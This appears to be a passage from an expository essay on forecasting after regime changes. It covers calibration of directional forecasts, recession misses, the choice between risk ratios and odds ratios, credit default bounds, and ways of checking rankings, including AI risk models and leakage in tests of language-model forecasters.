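A model's fit to past data is a poor guide to this choice. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, fitted two models to British monthly output in 2019 and 2020, including the lockdowns, and used them to forecast the next 18 months. The simpler model, which predicted each month from the month before, described the lockdowns very badly but forecast well. The second model added terms for the sudden drops and recoveries, which made it fit the past closely but forecast very poorly. The simpler model probably forecast well because the unexplained drops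 made output appear to have almost no tendency to return to a fixed mean, so its forecasts did not pull output back towards an outdated mean.

### One bad forecast or a new trend

A forecaster who sees an unexpectedly high value must decide what caused it before predicting the next change. If it was a freak result or a measurement error, the series will probably fall back. If the average has shifted, the series may stay near its new level, and if a steeper trend has begun, it will keep rising. A single high value is consistent with all three explanations.

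Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, look for a run of growing errors with the same sign, which usually means a new trend has started. In their simulations with 80 past observations, a statistical test detected a change in trend from the first new observation more than 90% of the time when the change in growth per period was at least four times the spread of the noise. When the change was twice the spread, the test reached a similar rate at the second observation. Smaller changes took longer to detect. Fitting a new trend to a single error is risky, because if the error came from a freak result, the correction can make the next forecasts worse.

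British inflation began to rise quickly in the spring of 2021 and passed 9% in late 2022. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2025), in *Forecasting UK Inflation over 2021–2024*, started with a model of the price level that included only the old trend. For both April and May 2021, the model forecast inflation below the previous month's figure, although inflation was rising. After they added a new trend, the forecasts up to September were close to the actual figures.

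The Bank of England also made large errors in this period. *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2026) attributes them partly to unpredictable shocks and partly to slow reactions. The comparison somewhat favours the researchers because they already knew the outcomes when they developed their method, although each forecast used only earlier prices.

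### Calibrated for values but not for direction

Many forecasters publish a distribution of possible values instead of a single number. Such a forecast also implies a probability that the quantity will not rise. For example, if a hospital has 100 patients this week and the forecast gives a 70% chance of 100 or fewer next week, the implied chance of no rise is 70%.

*Parity Calibration* (Chung, Rumack and Gupta, 2023) shows that even well-calibrated distributions can give badly wrong probabilities for whether the next value will rise or fall. Forecasts are parity calibrated if the next value is no higher than the current one on a fraction p of the occasions when the forecaster gives that outcome probability p. The usual check on a distribution instead tests, for example, whether 70% of outcomes fall below the forecast's 70th percentile.

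Their counterexample is a series that alternates between negative and positive values. Negative values are drawn from the lower half of a standard bell curve and positive ones from the upper half. A forecaster who issues the full bell curve every time is perfectly calibrated for values, because over many periods the outcomes follow that curve. But the series always falls after a positive value, whereas the forecast implies only a 54% chance of a fall if that value was 0.1. The usual calibration check doesn't detect this error because it doesn't take into account the order in which the values arrive.

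Chung and colleagues then tested real forecasts. They used combined forecasts of weekly COVID-19 cases from many American research groups, a neural network trained on weather records from the German city of Jena, and a model of how efficiently an experimental fusion reactor was running. They corrected the probabilities with online Platt scaling, which fits the same kind of line that gives a medical model's calibration slope and updates it as new outcomes arrive. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

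| Series | Calibration error for direction, before and after | AUC for direction, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases | 0.060 → 0.033 | 0.69 → 0.70 |
| Air pressure | 0.349 → 0.015 | 0.35 → 0.71 |
| Fusion reactor | 0.257 → 0.026 | 0.85 → 0.84 |

The fusion model gave the wrong probabilities but ranked the occasions well, so most of its high probabilities of a fall came before actual falls. The air pressure model ranked the occasions worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.35, and got the direction right only 40% of the time, even though its distributions were almost perfectly calibrated for values. During some stretches it gave at least an 80% chance of a fall, but pressure fell much less often. When a model is too low in one stretch and too high in another, the errors can balance over the whole record even though the predicted directions are wrong in each stretch.

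Chung and colleagues got better results when they trained a second pressure model only to predict rises and falls. Before any correction, its calibration error was 0.026 and its AUC was 0.65.

Better calibration for direction does not always improve decisions. In a simulation with the COVID-19 forecasts, a policymaker chose between tight, mild and no restrictions, and the losses depended on whether cases then rose. Online scaling reduced the total loss from 2,119 to 2,050. A version of the correction that periodically refitted the line to all past outcomes also reduced the calibration error, but it increased the loss to 2,196 because its forecasts were worse at separating rises from falls.

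In a new regime, forecasters can make these corrections only after they observe outcomes there. Until then, good calibration for values in the old regime does not ensure that predictions of direction are reliable in either regime.

### Turning points

In most years, most economies grow, so a forecaster who always predicts growth will usually be right about direction. But forecasts matter most to governments and businesses in the years when output falls. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compares the average forecast of private economists with outcomes in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It counts a recession whenever a country's output fell over a calendar year, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases.

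| Date of forecast | Recessions predicted (out of 153) | False alarms (out of 1,153 other years) |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 |

The forecasts made in April of the year before were right about the direction in 1,150 cases, or 88%. Always predicting growth would have been right in 1,153. Even in October of the recession year, the economists still expected growth in 35 of the 153 recessions.

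The International Monetary Fund did no better, missing 147 recessions in April of the year before and 40 in October of the same year. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported a wider count, in which the Fund had projected 111 slumps by the spring of the year they occurred, fewer than a quarter of those that happened.

For 134 of the 153 recession years, economists lowered their forecasts between April and October of the year before, but by far too little. The average forecast was 5.9 percentage points too high in April and still 4.8 points too high in October. A lowered forecast was also a weak warning of recession, because economists tended to lower their forecasts for ordinary years too, though more slowly.

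An and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including poor information, resistance to bad news and the damage a false alarm does to a forecaster's reputation. They found that economists also underestimated booms, by about 1.5 points even in December of the boom year. Fear of wrongly announcing a recession can't explain that, so they lean somewhat towards poor information as the explanation.

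Part of the failure also comes from asking for a single number. An economist who sees a 30% chance of recession will normally still give a central forecast of growth, which can hide considerable doubt. Probabilities show more of that doubt, though not necessarily in time. Morningstar's *Can economists help investors avoid recessions?* describes a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia survey in which economists gave a 17.9% chance in August 1990 that American output would fall in the next quarter. By November, with a recession under way, they gave a 41.5% chance of a fall in the following quarter.

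Differencing can't fix this problem, because a rule that follows recent changes will always be late at a turn. If a series goes 10, 12, 14, 13, 11, repeating the last change wrongly predicts a rise after 14 and gets the direction right only one step later. In annual data, that one-year delay can be as long as a whole recession.

Economists can also make the opposite mistake and predict a recession that doesn't come. In mid-2022, Bank of America's chief US economist predicted that a mild recession would begin by the end of that year, then later moved the date to 2024 (Fortune, 2023). Many others made similar predictions, but the recession had still not arrived by March 2025 (Constable, 2025).

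Some turning points are easier to predict because part of the cause is already in the data. Annual inflation compares today's prices with those of 12 months ago. If prices jump by 8% in one month and then stay flat, annual inflation will be 8% for a year and then drop to zero, and a forecaster can predict the drop as soon as the jump is over. Castle, Doornik and Hendry used prices up to April 2022 to forecast British inflation for the next 17 months, and their forecasts captured both the peak and the first eight monthly falls after it. They acknowledge that the fall partly reflected the high inflation of the year before, although the forecast also required a good estimate of how quickly prices would keep rising. The trend in prices changed again in October 2023, and the model missed that change.

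## Relative size and the way back to absolute levels

A forecast that a risk will double is a stronger claim than a forecast that it will rise, because a risk can rise without doubling. Anyone who applies a doubling to new conditions also has to assume that the ratio stays the same there, rather than the difference or some other measure of change.

Suppose a chemical raises the risk of an illness from 2% to 4% among workers at one factory. The risk difference is 2 percentage points and the risk ratio is 2. The odds ratio is (0.04/0.96) / (0.02/0.98) = 2.04. The survival ratio, which compares the chances of staying well, is 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. All four fit the factory's figures exactly, but they give very different forecasts for people whose baseline risk (their risk without the chemical) is different.

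| Measure that stays constant | Forecast for a 0.1% baseline | Forecast for a 20% baseline | Forecast for a 60% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference (2 points) | 2.1% | 22% | 62% |
| Risk ratio (2) | 0.2% | 40% | 120% |
| Odds ratio (2.04) | 0.2% | 34% | 75% |
| Survival ratio (0.98) | 2.1% | 22% | 61% |

Doubling a 60% risk gives an impossible 120%. Applying the odds ratio of 2.04 instead gives 75%, because a 60% risk has odds of 1.5, and multiplying those by 2.04 gives odds of 3.06, or a probability of 3.06/4.06. *Pitfalls of using the risk ratio in meta‐analysis* notes that analysts have to impose explicit limits to keep probabilities below 100% when they use risk ratios, but not when they use odds ratios. A possible forecast can still be wrong, however, and at this baseline the risk difference and the survival ratio also give possible answers, both much lower than 75%.

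The risk rises in every cell of the table, so a forecaster who doesn't know which measure will stay constant can still predict the direction of the change. Its size depends on the measure. At a baseline of 0.1%, the highest forecast is about ten times the lowest. Forecasters face the same choice of measure in AI risk models when they multiply a baseline by an estimated uplift.

### The medical argument over ratios

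Doctors must choose a measure of effect whenever they apply a trial's result to patients whose risk differs from the participants'. In *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020) call for researchers to replace the risk ratio with the odds ratio. They argue that the risk ratio moves towards 1 as an outcome becomes more common, even if the strength of the effect is the same.

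In an example invented by Doi and colleagues, 77% of people with lung cancer and 58% of people without it smoke at least ten cigarettes a day. If 10% of the population has lung cancer, the risk is 12.9% for these smokers and 5.7% for everyone else, a ratio of 2.2. If 90% has it, the risks are 92% and 83%, a ratio of 1.1. The odds ratio is 2.4 in both cases. They also examined 140,620 trials from the Cochrane database, a collection of medical reviews, and found no association between the odds ratio and how common the outcome was.

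In the smoking example, we assume that the two shares of smokers stay fixed, which guarantees a constant odds ratio. Xiao, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"*, call this kind of reasoning circular. We made the same assumption in the rain example. Van Amsterdam's theory suggests that the assumption is more plausible for a symptom of an illness than for a cause, such as smoking.

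An earlier paper from the same side, *Is OR "portable" in meta-analysis?* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2020), objects that the 140,620 trials covered unrelated treatments, which could hide a pattern within each treatment. The researchers therefore looked within 40,243 meta-analyses of at least three studies each. In nearly half, the rank correlation between the odds ratio and the baseline risk was above 0.5 or below −0.5. Most of the correlations were negative, so odds ratios tended to be higher where the baseline risk was lower.

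This evidence is weaker than it looks, because chance produces large correlations in small sets of studies. Two unrelated rankings of three studies have a correlation of 1 or −1 a third of the time. With four studies, the correlation is above 0.5 or below −0.5 in 42% of cases. Chance also tends to make the correlation negative, because a control group that happens to have many illnesses gives its study both a high baseline and a low odds ratio.

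In their later paper, Xiao and colleagues compared both ratios across 20,198 meta-analyses. They found that how well each carried over varied between settings, and concluded that neither is universally portable. A further reply from Doi's group, *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk*, still recommends using the odds ratio and converting it to ordinary risks only for interpretation.

*Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) illustrates another drawback of the odds ratio with an invented population. A treatment raises the risk of an event from 20% to 60% for women and from 0.6% to 3.5% for men. The odds ratio is 6 for each sex but 3.9 for the whole population, which has ten times as many men as women. With a different share of women, the overall odds ratio would change even if the treatment affected each sex as before.

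Colnet and colleagues favour the risk difference. To forecast the average effect in a new population, a researcher can average the risk differences across groups, weighting each by the group's share of that population. This requires information only about characteristics that change the risk difference, not about every characteristic that changes the baseline risk. The risk difference can still vary between groups. In a blood pressure study they use as an example, treatment reduced stroke risk to about 0.6 times its original level, both in patients with a 20% risk and in patients with a 1.5% risk. The risk difference was 8 percentage points in the first group and 0.6 in the second.

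Large surveys also provide little support for the risk difference. Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, reanalysed 64,929 Cochrane meta-analyses and found that risk differences generally varied more between studies than either ratio did. Earlier claims that they vary more relied on how often statistical tests rejected a constant effect, and Shrier, Poole and Vanderweele question that evidence in *Is the risk difference really a more heterogeneous measure?* Zhao and colleagues also measured the amount of variation, but they warn that their measures are uncertain, especially with few studies or rare events.

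### Choosing a measure from the mechanism

Knowing how an effect comes about helps a forecaster choose a measure for it. Colnet and colleagues discuss an imaginary trial of Russian roulette, in which each player has a one in six chance of being shot. The game adds deaths only among people who would otherwise have survived the trial period. If 10% would have died anyway, the game raises the death rate by 0.9/6, or 15 percentage points. If 70% would have died anyway, it raises the rate by only 5 points. The risk ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.07 and the odds ratio from 3 to 1.3, but the survival ratio is 5/6 in both populations.

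*Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021) develops this into a general rule, following a recommendation Sheps made in 1958. If a treatment does harm by causing the outcome in some people who would have escaped it, the survival ratio should carry over. If it does good by preventing the outcome in some people who would have had it, the risk ratio should carry over. In both cases, the share of such people whom the treatment affects must stay the same. According to the paper, this model will rarely describe reality perfectly.

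If the factory chemical works like this, it causes illness in about 2% of the people who would otherwise have stayed well, and the right forecast for a 60% baseline is 61%. If it instead makes people more vulnerable to the existing causes of the illness, its effect may be closer to a doubling, at least while the risk is low. The factory's figures fit both explanations. Data from a second group of workers with a 20% baseline could show which is right, because the forecasts for that group range from 22% to 40%.

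### Temperatures and changes in temperature

Climate scientists usually forecast how much the temperature will change from a reference period rather than the temperature itself. Global climate models differ by up to about 3°C in their estimates of the Earth's average surface temperature in recent decades, which is roughly twice the warming since the nineteenth century. Their estimates of how much the Earth has warmed are much closer. Forecasts of change for the next few decades are also fairly close together. Watson-Parris and colleagues, for example, found a range of just under one degree for 2050.

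The usual explanation is that subtracting one temperature from another removes any constant error, as in the invariance table. Basic physics suggests why a model's error should stay nearly constant. The Earth warms until it gives off as much energy as it absorbs. A simple warm body radiates energy in proportion to T⁴, where T is its temperature above absolute zero, so each extra degree increases the radiation by an amount proportional to T³. This increase is only about 3% smaller at 285 degrees above absolute zero than at 288, which is close to the Earth's actual average. If this were the only effect, a model that is 3 degrees too cold would overestimate future warming by about 3%.

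Other processes depend more on the actual temperature. Suppose the winter average in a valley is −1°C, but a model puts it at −4°C. If the model correctly predicts 2 degrees of warming, the valley will reach +1°C, and much of its snowfall will turn to rain. The model's temperature will rise only to −2°C, so anyone who relies on its snowfall output will expect the snow to remain. Snow and ice also reflect sunlight, so an error about where they melt can affect the predicted warming.

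Subtraction also doesn't remove errors in how strongly a model responds to greenhouse gases. Watson-Parris and colleagues' benchmark allows 1 to 7 degrees of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide. That range is wider than the spread in the models' estimates of the present temperature, so a change is not always better known than a level.

Past forecasts of the warming trend have also missed, including seven of the 17 that Hausfather and colleagues checked. When they compared warming per unit of forcing instead, only three missed. But a city planning its flood defences needs a forecast of the warming itself, which also requires forecasting emissions.

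In the valley, forecasters can recover the absolute temperature by adding the 2 degrees of warming the model predicts to the measured −1°C, which gives 1°C. This works if the model's error stays constant, and it requires no outcomes from the new regime.

### Correcting the average and keeping the order

Forecasters of probabilities can make a similar correction once a few outcomes arrive. In intercept recalibration, they add the same number, c, to the log-odds of every forecast:

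corrected log-odds = log-odds of the forecast + c.

The correction multiplies the odds of every forecast by the same factor, chosen so that the average corrected forecast equals the share of cases in which the event happened. Because the correction is an increasing function, it doesn't change the order of the forecasts or the AUC.

In the hospital example with five patients, the forecasts of 50% to 90% added up to 3.5 expected deaths, but two patients died. Multiplying all the odds by about 0.24 lowers the forecasts to 19%, 27%, 36%, 49% and 69%, which add up to two. They are still higher than the true risks, which add up to only 1.35, because the multiplier was chosen to match a death count that was partly bad luck.

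Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, used intercept recalibration on a model for Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness that can damage the arteries of the heart. The model forecasts which children have medium or giant aneurysms, dangerous bulges in those arteries. Only 2.4% of the children in the training data had them, so the researchers generated extra examples to raise the share to 49%. This gave the model more cases to learn from but made its forecasts about 18 times too high on average in a test group from the same hospital.

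After recalibration, the average forecast matched the observed rate. The calibration slope was 0.94 before and after, so the forecasts were already about the right distance apart on the log-odds scale. Zhang and colleagues chose c using the same test group, so the match in the average is not independent evidence that the correction works. The test group contained only 16 children with these aneurysms, and the 95% interval for the ratio of observed to forecast cases ran from 0.5 to 2. The corrected model still overestimated the risk for the children with the highest forecasts.

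When events are rare, the typical error in an estimated average is about 1/√n of its value, where n is the number of events. The error is about 50% with four events and 10% with a hundred. A rough correction therefore needs few events, but it fixes only the average. The Seoul surgery model had a slope of 0.28 in Chengdu, so changing only the intercept would have left its forecasts much too far apart. Correcting the slope as well takes more outcomes, spread across low and high forecasts.

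The choice of measure matters here too. *The art of probability-of-default curve calibration* (Tasche, 2012) studies how to adjust the default rates of credit ratings when the average changes. A default is a failure to repay a debt. Among companies rated by S&P, the average default rate fell from 3.99% in 2009 to 1.14% in 2010. A forecaster who knew in advance the 2010 average and the number of companies in each grade could have matched that average by multiplying either all the 2009 rates or all the 2009 odds by a single factor.

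| Grade | Rate in 2009 | Forecast from multiplying rates | Forecast from multiplying odds | Actual rate in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B− | 17.2% | 4.5% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| CCC–C (lowest) | 48.4% | 12.8% | 15.7% | 22.3% |

Multiplying the odds comes closer for both grades, but neither method is very accurate, even with the correct average. Tasche considers the popular practice of multiplying rates theoretically questionable. In tests on a small amount of data, a method based on how much more often defaulters appear in each grade than survivors do performed better.

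### Upper limits when nothing has happened

If no events have occurred, there is no average to match, and setting every risk to zero would be reckless. Banks face this problem with their safest loans, which can go years without a default. Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, show that ranking the borrowers is enough to set an upper limit on the default probability for each grade.

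Suppose a bank has 100 borrowers in grade A, 400 in grade B and 300 in grade C, ranked from safest to riskiest, and none defaults in a year. If each borrower in grade C has a default risk of p, and defaults are independent, the chance of seeing none among the 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 90% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 10%:

p = 1 − 0.1^(1/300) = 0.76%.

Any higher risk would have made a year without defaults less than 10% likely.

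The ranking then gives tighter bounds for the better grades. Borrowers in grade B are at most as risky as those in C, so the worst case for B is that the two grades are equally risky. In that case, the bank has seen 700 such borrowers without a default, and the bound is 1 − 0.1^(1/700), or 0.33%. For grade A, the worst case is that all 800 borrowers are equally risky, which gives 0.29%. Without the ranking, the bank could use only the 100 borrowers in grade A, and the bound would be 2.28%. The assumed ranking therefore lowers the bound on grade A's absolute risk by a factor of almost eight.

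These bounds are not estimates of the risks, and their ratios are a poor guide to relative risk. The bound for C is 2.6 times the bound for A, but that ratio depends only on the numbers of borrowers. If grade C had 30 borrowers instead of 300, its bound would be 7.4%.

The bounds also depend on the chosen confidence level. For grade A, the bound is 0.09% at 50% confidence and 0.86% at 99.9%. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (Tasche, 2011) avoids this choice by starting with a prior under which every default rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. For 300 independent borrowers with no defaults, the average of the updated distribution is 1/302, or 0.33%. A bank that uses this method still has to justify its prior.

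Independence is a doubtful assumption for loans, because a recession can push many borrowers into default together. A year without defaults may therefore mean only that the economy did well. Pluto and Tasche allow for this with a model in which a shared factor partly determines the value of each borrower's assets. They set the correlation between any two borrowers' asset values at 12%, the lowest value in the international banking rules for corporate loans.

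| Grade | Borrowers used for the bound | 90% bound, independent defaults | 90% bound, correlated defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 0.29% | 0.86% |
| B | 700 | 0.33% | 0.96% |
| C | 300 | 0.76% | 1.89% |

A modest correlation between borrowers makes the bounds two and a half to three times as large. Although shared error makes an ordering more reliable, a record without defaults is less informative about the level of risk when borrowers share the same luck. More years of data lower the bounds because they include different economic conditions. With five years free of defaults and only a weak link between one year and the next, the bounds for correlated borrowers fall to 0.11%, 0.13% and 0.26%.

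A wrong ranking is harder to notice. If the 100 borrowers in grade A actually have a 2% risk of default, higher than in either of the other grades, there is still a 13% chance that none of them defaults in a given year. The bank would then publish a bound of 0.29%, about a seventh of the true risk, and could not detect the mistake from its records.

Even when defaults occur, they may not settle whether the ranking is right. In 2009, five of the 459 companies that S&P rated BBB− defaulted, but none of the 266 in the next grade down, BB+, did. If the two grades had been equally risky, all five defaults would have fallen in BBB− about 10% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence against the ranking. Pluto and Tasche leave open how many contradictory defaults would justify rejecting an assumed order.

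If a few borrowers have defaulted, a bank can also combine the ranking with the observed average default rate. Suppose two borrowers in grade B and one in grade C default. Assuming independent defaults, the 90% upper bounds on the default probabilities for grades A, B and C are 0.83%, 0.95% and 1.29%, well above the overall rate of 3 in 800, or 0.375%. Multiplying the bounds by 0.35 gives 0.29%, 0.34% and 0.46%, which keeps the order and makes their average across all borrowers match the overall rate. But this removes the entire safety margin. Pluto and Tasche prefer to scale the bounds to an upper limit for the overall rate, which gives 0.65%, 0.74% and 1.01%.

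All of these calculations require borrowers whom the bank has watched for a year. A record without events is still outcome data, but it puts an upper bound on the risk only in the regime in which the bank collected it. If a new regime begins, the count starts again. After one case without an event, the 90% upper confidence bound on the risk is 90%, and after ten independent cases it is 21%.

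## How comparative forecasts are checked

Before outcomes arrive, forecasters can find good reasons to reject a comparative claim, but they can't confirm one. They can only compare it with what they already have, such as a model, expert opinions or records from an old regime, and all of these may be wrong about the new regime. Once outcomes arrive, forecasters can score their claims, though a high score sometimes shows only that the answers were easy to guess.

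People who estimate the risks of AI rely heavily on checks that don't require observed outcomes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to model catastrophic risks, such as AI-assisted biological attacks. Waiting for a catastrophe to test the models would defeat their purpose, so Jackson and colleagues propose several partial checks. They add that passing these checks makes a model less vulnerable to bad inputs but does not guarantee that it represents real risks accurately.

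### Varying the inputs

Suppose a coastal town wants to know whether storms or wildfires will do more damage in a warmer climate. For each hazard, its engineers multiply the number of events a year by the chance that the defences fail and by the cost of a failure.

| Hazard | Events a year | Chance that defences fail | Cost of a failure | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storms | 0.2 | 50% | $40 million | $4 million |
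| Wildfires | 0.1 | 30% | $100 million | $3 million |

In a sensitivity analysis, the engineers change the inputs within a plausible range and see whether the order changes. If they change one input at a time by 10%, storms always rank above wildfires, because the lowest figure for storms is $3.6 million and the highest for wildfires is $3.3 million. But if they lower all three storm inputs by 5% and raise all three wildfire inputs by 5%, wildfires rank higher, at $3.47 million against $3.43 million. Changing one input at a time can therefore make an order look much more reliable than it is.

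The chance of such a combination depends on how the errors are linked. If both costs depend on the same builders' prices, an error in those prices multiplies both figures by the same factor and can't change their order. Errors in several inputs for the same hazard are more likely to change the order, because they can add up. A model with five inputs has ten pairs whose errors might be linked, and a model with ten inputs has 45. Jackson and colleagues note that most current AI risk models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection.

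A sensitivity analysis can refute the claim that storms will clearly do more damage. If the order never changes, the analysis supports the claim only for the ranges the engineers tried and the model they used. Changing these six inputs would not reveal that storms also bring down power lines and start fires.

### Finding the smallest error that reverses the order

The engineers can also calculate how large the errors must be to reverse the order. It flips if the true figure for storms is more than 25% lower than forecast, or if the true figure for wildfires is more than a third higher. If both forecasts are wrong, it flips when storms are 14% lower and wildfires 15% higher. If the error is spread evenly over all six inputs, just under 5% in each is enough. The engineers can then ask whether errors of that size are plausible. If past estimates of fire damage were often wrong by a factor of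 two, they have no reason to trust the order. Small past errors would be more encouraging, but errors may grow in a new regime.

A simulation in *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (Preciado, 2026) shows how small a change can reverse a comparison. In it, a controller uses a wind forecast to plan a moving object's next six steps. Preciado trained a simple forecaster, then corrected it in two ways. One correction used information about how the wind would affect the cost of the chosen plan, and the other used only general features such as the object's position and speed. The table shows how far, on average, each version misjudged the value of its own plans.

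| Mix of starting speeds | Plan-based correction | General correction |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest starts nine times as common as fastest | 0.0052 | 0.0140 |
| All equally common | 0.0091 | 0.0104 |
| Fastest starts nine times as common as slowest | 0.0129 | 0.0067 |

The plan-based correction has the smaller error in the first two rows and the larger error in the third. The errors change linearly with the mix, so we can calculate where their order reverses, which is when the fastest starts are about a third more common than the slowest.

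Preciado could calculate these errors exactly because the simulation's true probabilities were known. An engineer with real data would have to estimate them. From 2,000 simulated runs, the upper bounds on the two errors across the range of mixes were 0.177 and 0.203, more than ten times the true values and much too loose to show which correction was better. A later sample of 100,000 runs showed that both errors stayed below 0.04 across that range. A user who can tolerate an error of 0.04 could therefore accept either correction but still could not rank them, so in this case a rough claim about levels was easier to support than an ordering.

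The calculation also assumes that only the mix of starting conditions changes, and that the chance of each kind of wind after a given start stays the same. If those chances changed too, no number of old runs could show which correction would be better.

### Ranking the causes

Officials often want to know which cause of a risk matters most so that they can address it first. The answer is an ordering claim about a model's inputs. Suppose storms now cost the town $1 million a year, based on 0.1 events a year, a 40% chance of failure in each event and a cost of $25 million per failure. The forecast of $4 million a year assumes that these inputs rise to 0.2 events, 50% and $40 million. Doubling the number of events adds $1 million if the engineers change that input first and $2 million if they change it last, so the share of the $3 million increase that comes from more frequent storms depends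 on the order of the changes.

The Shapley value solves this by averaging an input's contribution over every possible order, of which there are six here. More frequent storms add $1 million in two of them, $1.25 million in one, $1.6 million in one and $2 million in two, so the average is $1.475 million. The same calculation gives $1.025 million for the higher cost and $0.5 million for weaker defences, and the three values add up to $3 million.

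Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether this ranking stays the same when different experts supply the inputs. Suppose a second group expects only 25% more storms but thinks the chance of failure will double to 80%. The forecast is still $4 million, but weaker defences account for $1.475 million and more frequent storms for $0.5 million. The two groups agree on the total but rank the causes differently, so the town has no good grounds for saying that storm frequency matters more than the state of its defences.

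If every group of experts gives the same ranking, the model is at least internally coherent. But the experts may have read the same studies and made the same mistake, and agreement among models has the same weakness.

### Looking for contradictions

When two forecasts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, even if the forecaster can't tell which. Suppose someone gives a robot a 30% chance of assembling a bookcase and a 40% chance of assembling the same bookcase and then carrying it upstairs. By Keynes's rule about conjunctions, the longer task can't be more likely to succeed. Likewise, an event can't be more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2035. The rule applies only when one task contains the other, because a separate task that looks harder to people may be easier for a machine.

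Contradictions can also appear when people combine forecasts. Suppose three forecasters rank three risks from highest to lowest as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. Each forecaster is consistent, but the three majority judgments can't all be true.

Removing every contradiction still leaves many possible answers. Five risks can be ranked in 120 consistent ways, and if no two risks are equal, only one of those rankings is correct.

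Lee and Ren (2026), in *Conformal ordering*, build consistency into a method for deciding which parts of a ranking to trust. For example, if it certifies that the third of four ranked items will exceed the second, it must also certify that the fourth will exceed the first. The user can limit either the chance of certifying even one wrong pair or the average share of certified pairs that are wrong. Such limits matter because errors accumulate across pairs. Twelve items form 66 pairs, so a forecaster who accepts a 5% chance of error in each should expect about three mistakes.

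The method needs past outcomes, and its guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. A change of regime usually breaks that condition. Lee and Ren also prove that, for the stricter limit, the method can certify very little without enough past cases. The method therefore becomes useful in a new regime only after outcomes from that regime have accumulated.

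### Replaying an earlier change

Forecasters can also test a method on a regime change that has already happened. An economist could take British data up to the day before the 1984 law on bank interest, apply the method, and compare its predictions with what followed. If the method gets most directions wrong, that is a reason to doubt it. Success would show only that it worked for one past change, which may have little in common with the next.

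The hard part of testing AI forecasters on past events is keeping later knowledge out. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes several ways it gets in. The choice of question can give away the answer. Someone in 2021 might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. A forecaster who knows that the test is taking place in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set and 10% in another had similar flaws. Questions written from later news reports can also contain shortcuts, which let even weak classifiers correctly answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in one such set.

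Search engines leak information too. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned pages about American politics, although most people did not connect that date with politics until 2021. AI developers publish a knowledge cutoff date for their models, but some models seem to contain information about slightly later events. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by the date of the test, searching only sources with reliable dates, and leaving a gap of a few months after a model's stated cutoff. These precautions don't help with human forecasters, who can't forget what happened. Whoever picks the 1984 law as a test also knows that it mattered, which forecasters at the time did not know.

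Disguising the events helps to some extent. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) tests language models on real changes in organisations, such as software teams adopting AI coding assistants. For 37 of the 38 changes first considered, at least one model identified the source. The researchers strengthened the disguises, then asked each model directly about the outcomes, mixing in questions about changes that never happened. They removed 29 model-change pairs where the model's answers suggested prior knowledge of the result.

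### Testing one assumption at a time

Researchers may still be able to test part of a risk model when nobody can test the whole. Jackson and colleagues suggest doing this with randomised trials. If a model assumes that an AI system doubles a novice's chance of completing one step of a cyberattack, researchers can give the system to some novices and not others, then compare their success. A different result would refute that assumption, while a matching result would support it only for that step and for people and systems like those in the trial.

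They also recommend keeping a list of a model's assumptions, with the evidence for each and how confident the modellers are in it. New evidence, rather than a fixed calendar, should prompt an update. For a comparative claim, the most useful entries are the conditions that would reverse it. The town could record that storms no longer come first if a failure costs less than $30 million. An engineer who later sees a $25 million repair bill will know which claim to reconsider.

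### Scoring an order

Once outcomes arrive, the simplest score for a ranking is the share of pairs in the right order. Suppose a forecaster ranks five cities by next year's rainfall as A, B, C, D, E, from wettest to driest, and the true order is B, A, C, E, D. Five cities form ten pairs, and only A–B and D–E are the wrong way round, so the share is 80%. Kendall's tau puts the same information on a scale from −1 to 1:

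tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

If a forecast orders 8 of 10 pairs correctly and 2 incorrectly, Kendall's tau is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. Without ties, tau is twice the share of correctly ordered pairs, minus 1. That share is like the AUC, except that it counts every pair, while the AUC counts only pairs of one positive and one negative case.

Both scores penalize misordering two almost equally wet cities as much as misordering a desert and a rainforest. A forecaster may reasonably decline to order close pairs, but should then report how many pairs the claims cover, because getting the three easiest pairs right is less impressive than getting eight out of ten right.

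The score also means little unless it is compared with the score of a simple rule. If ordering the pairs by last year's rainfall also gets eight right, the forecaster did no better than that rule.

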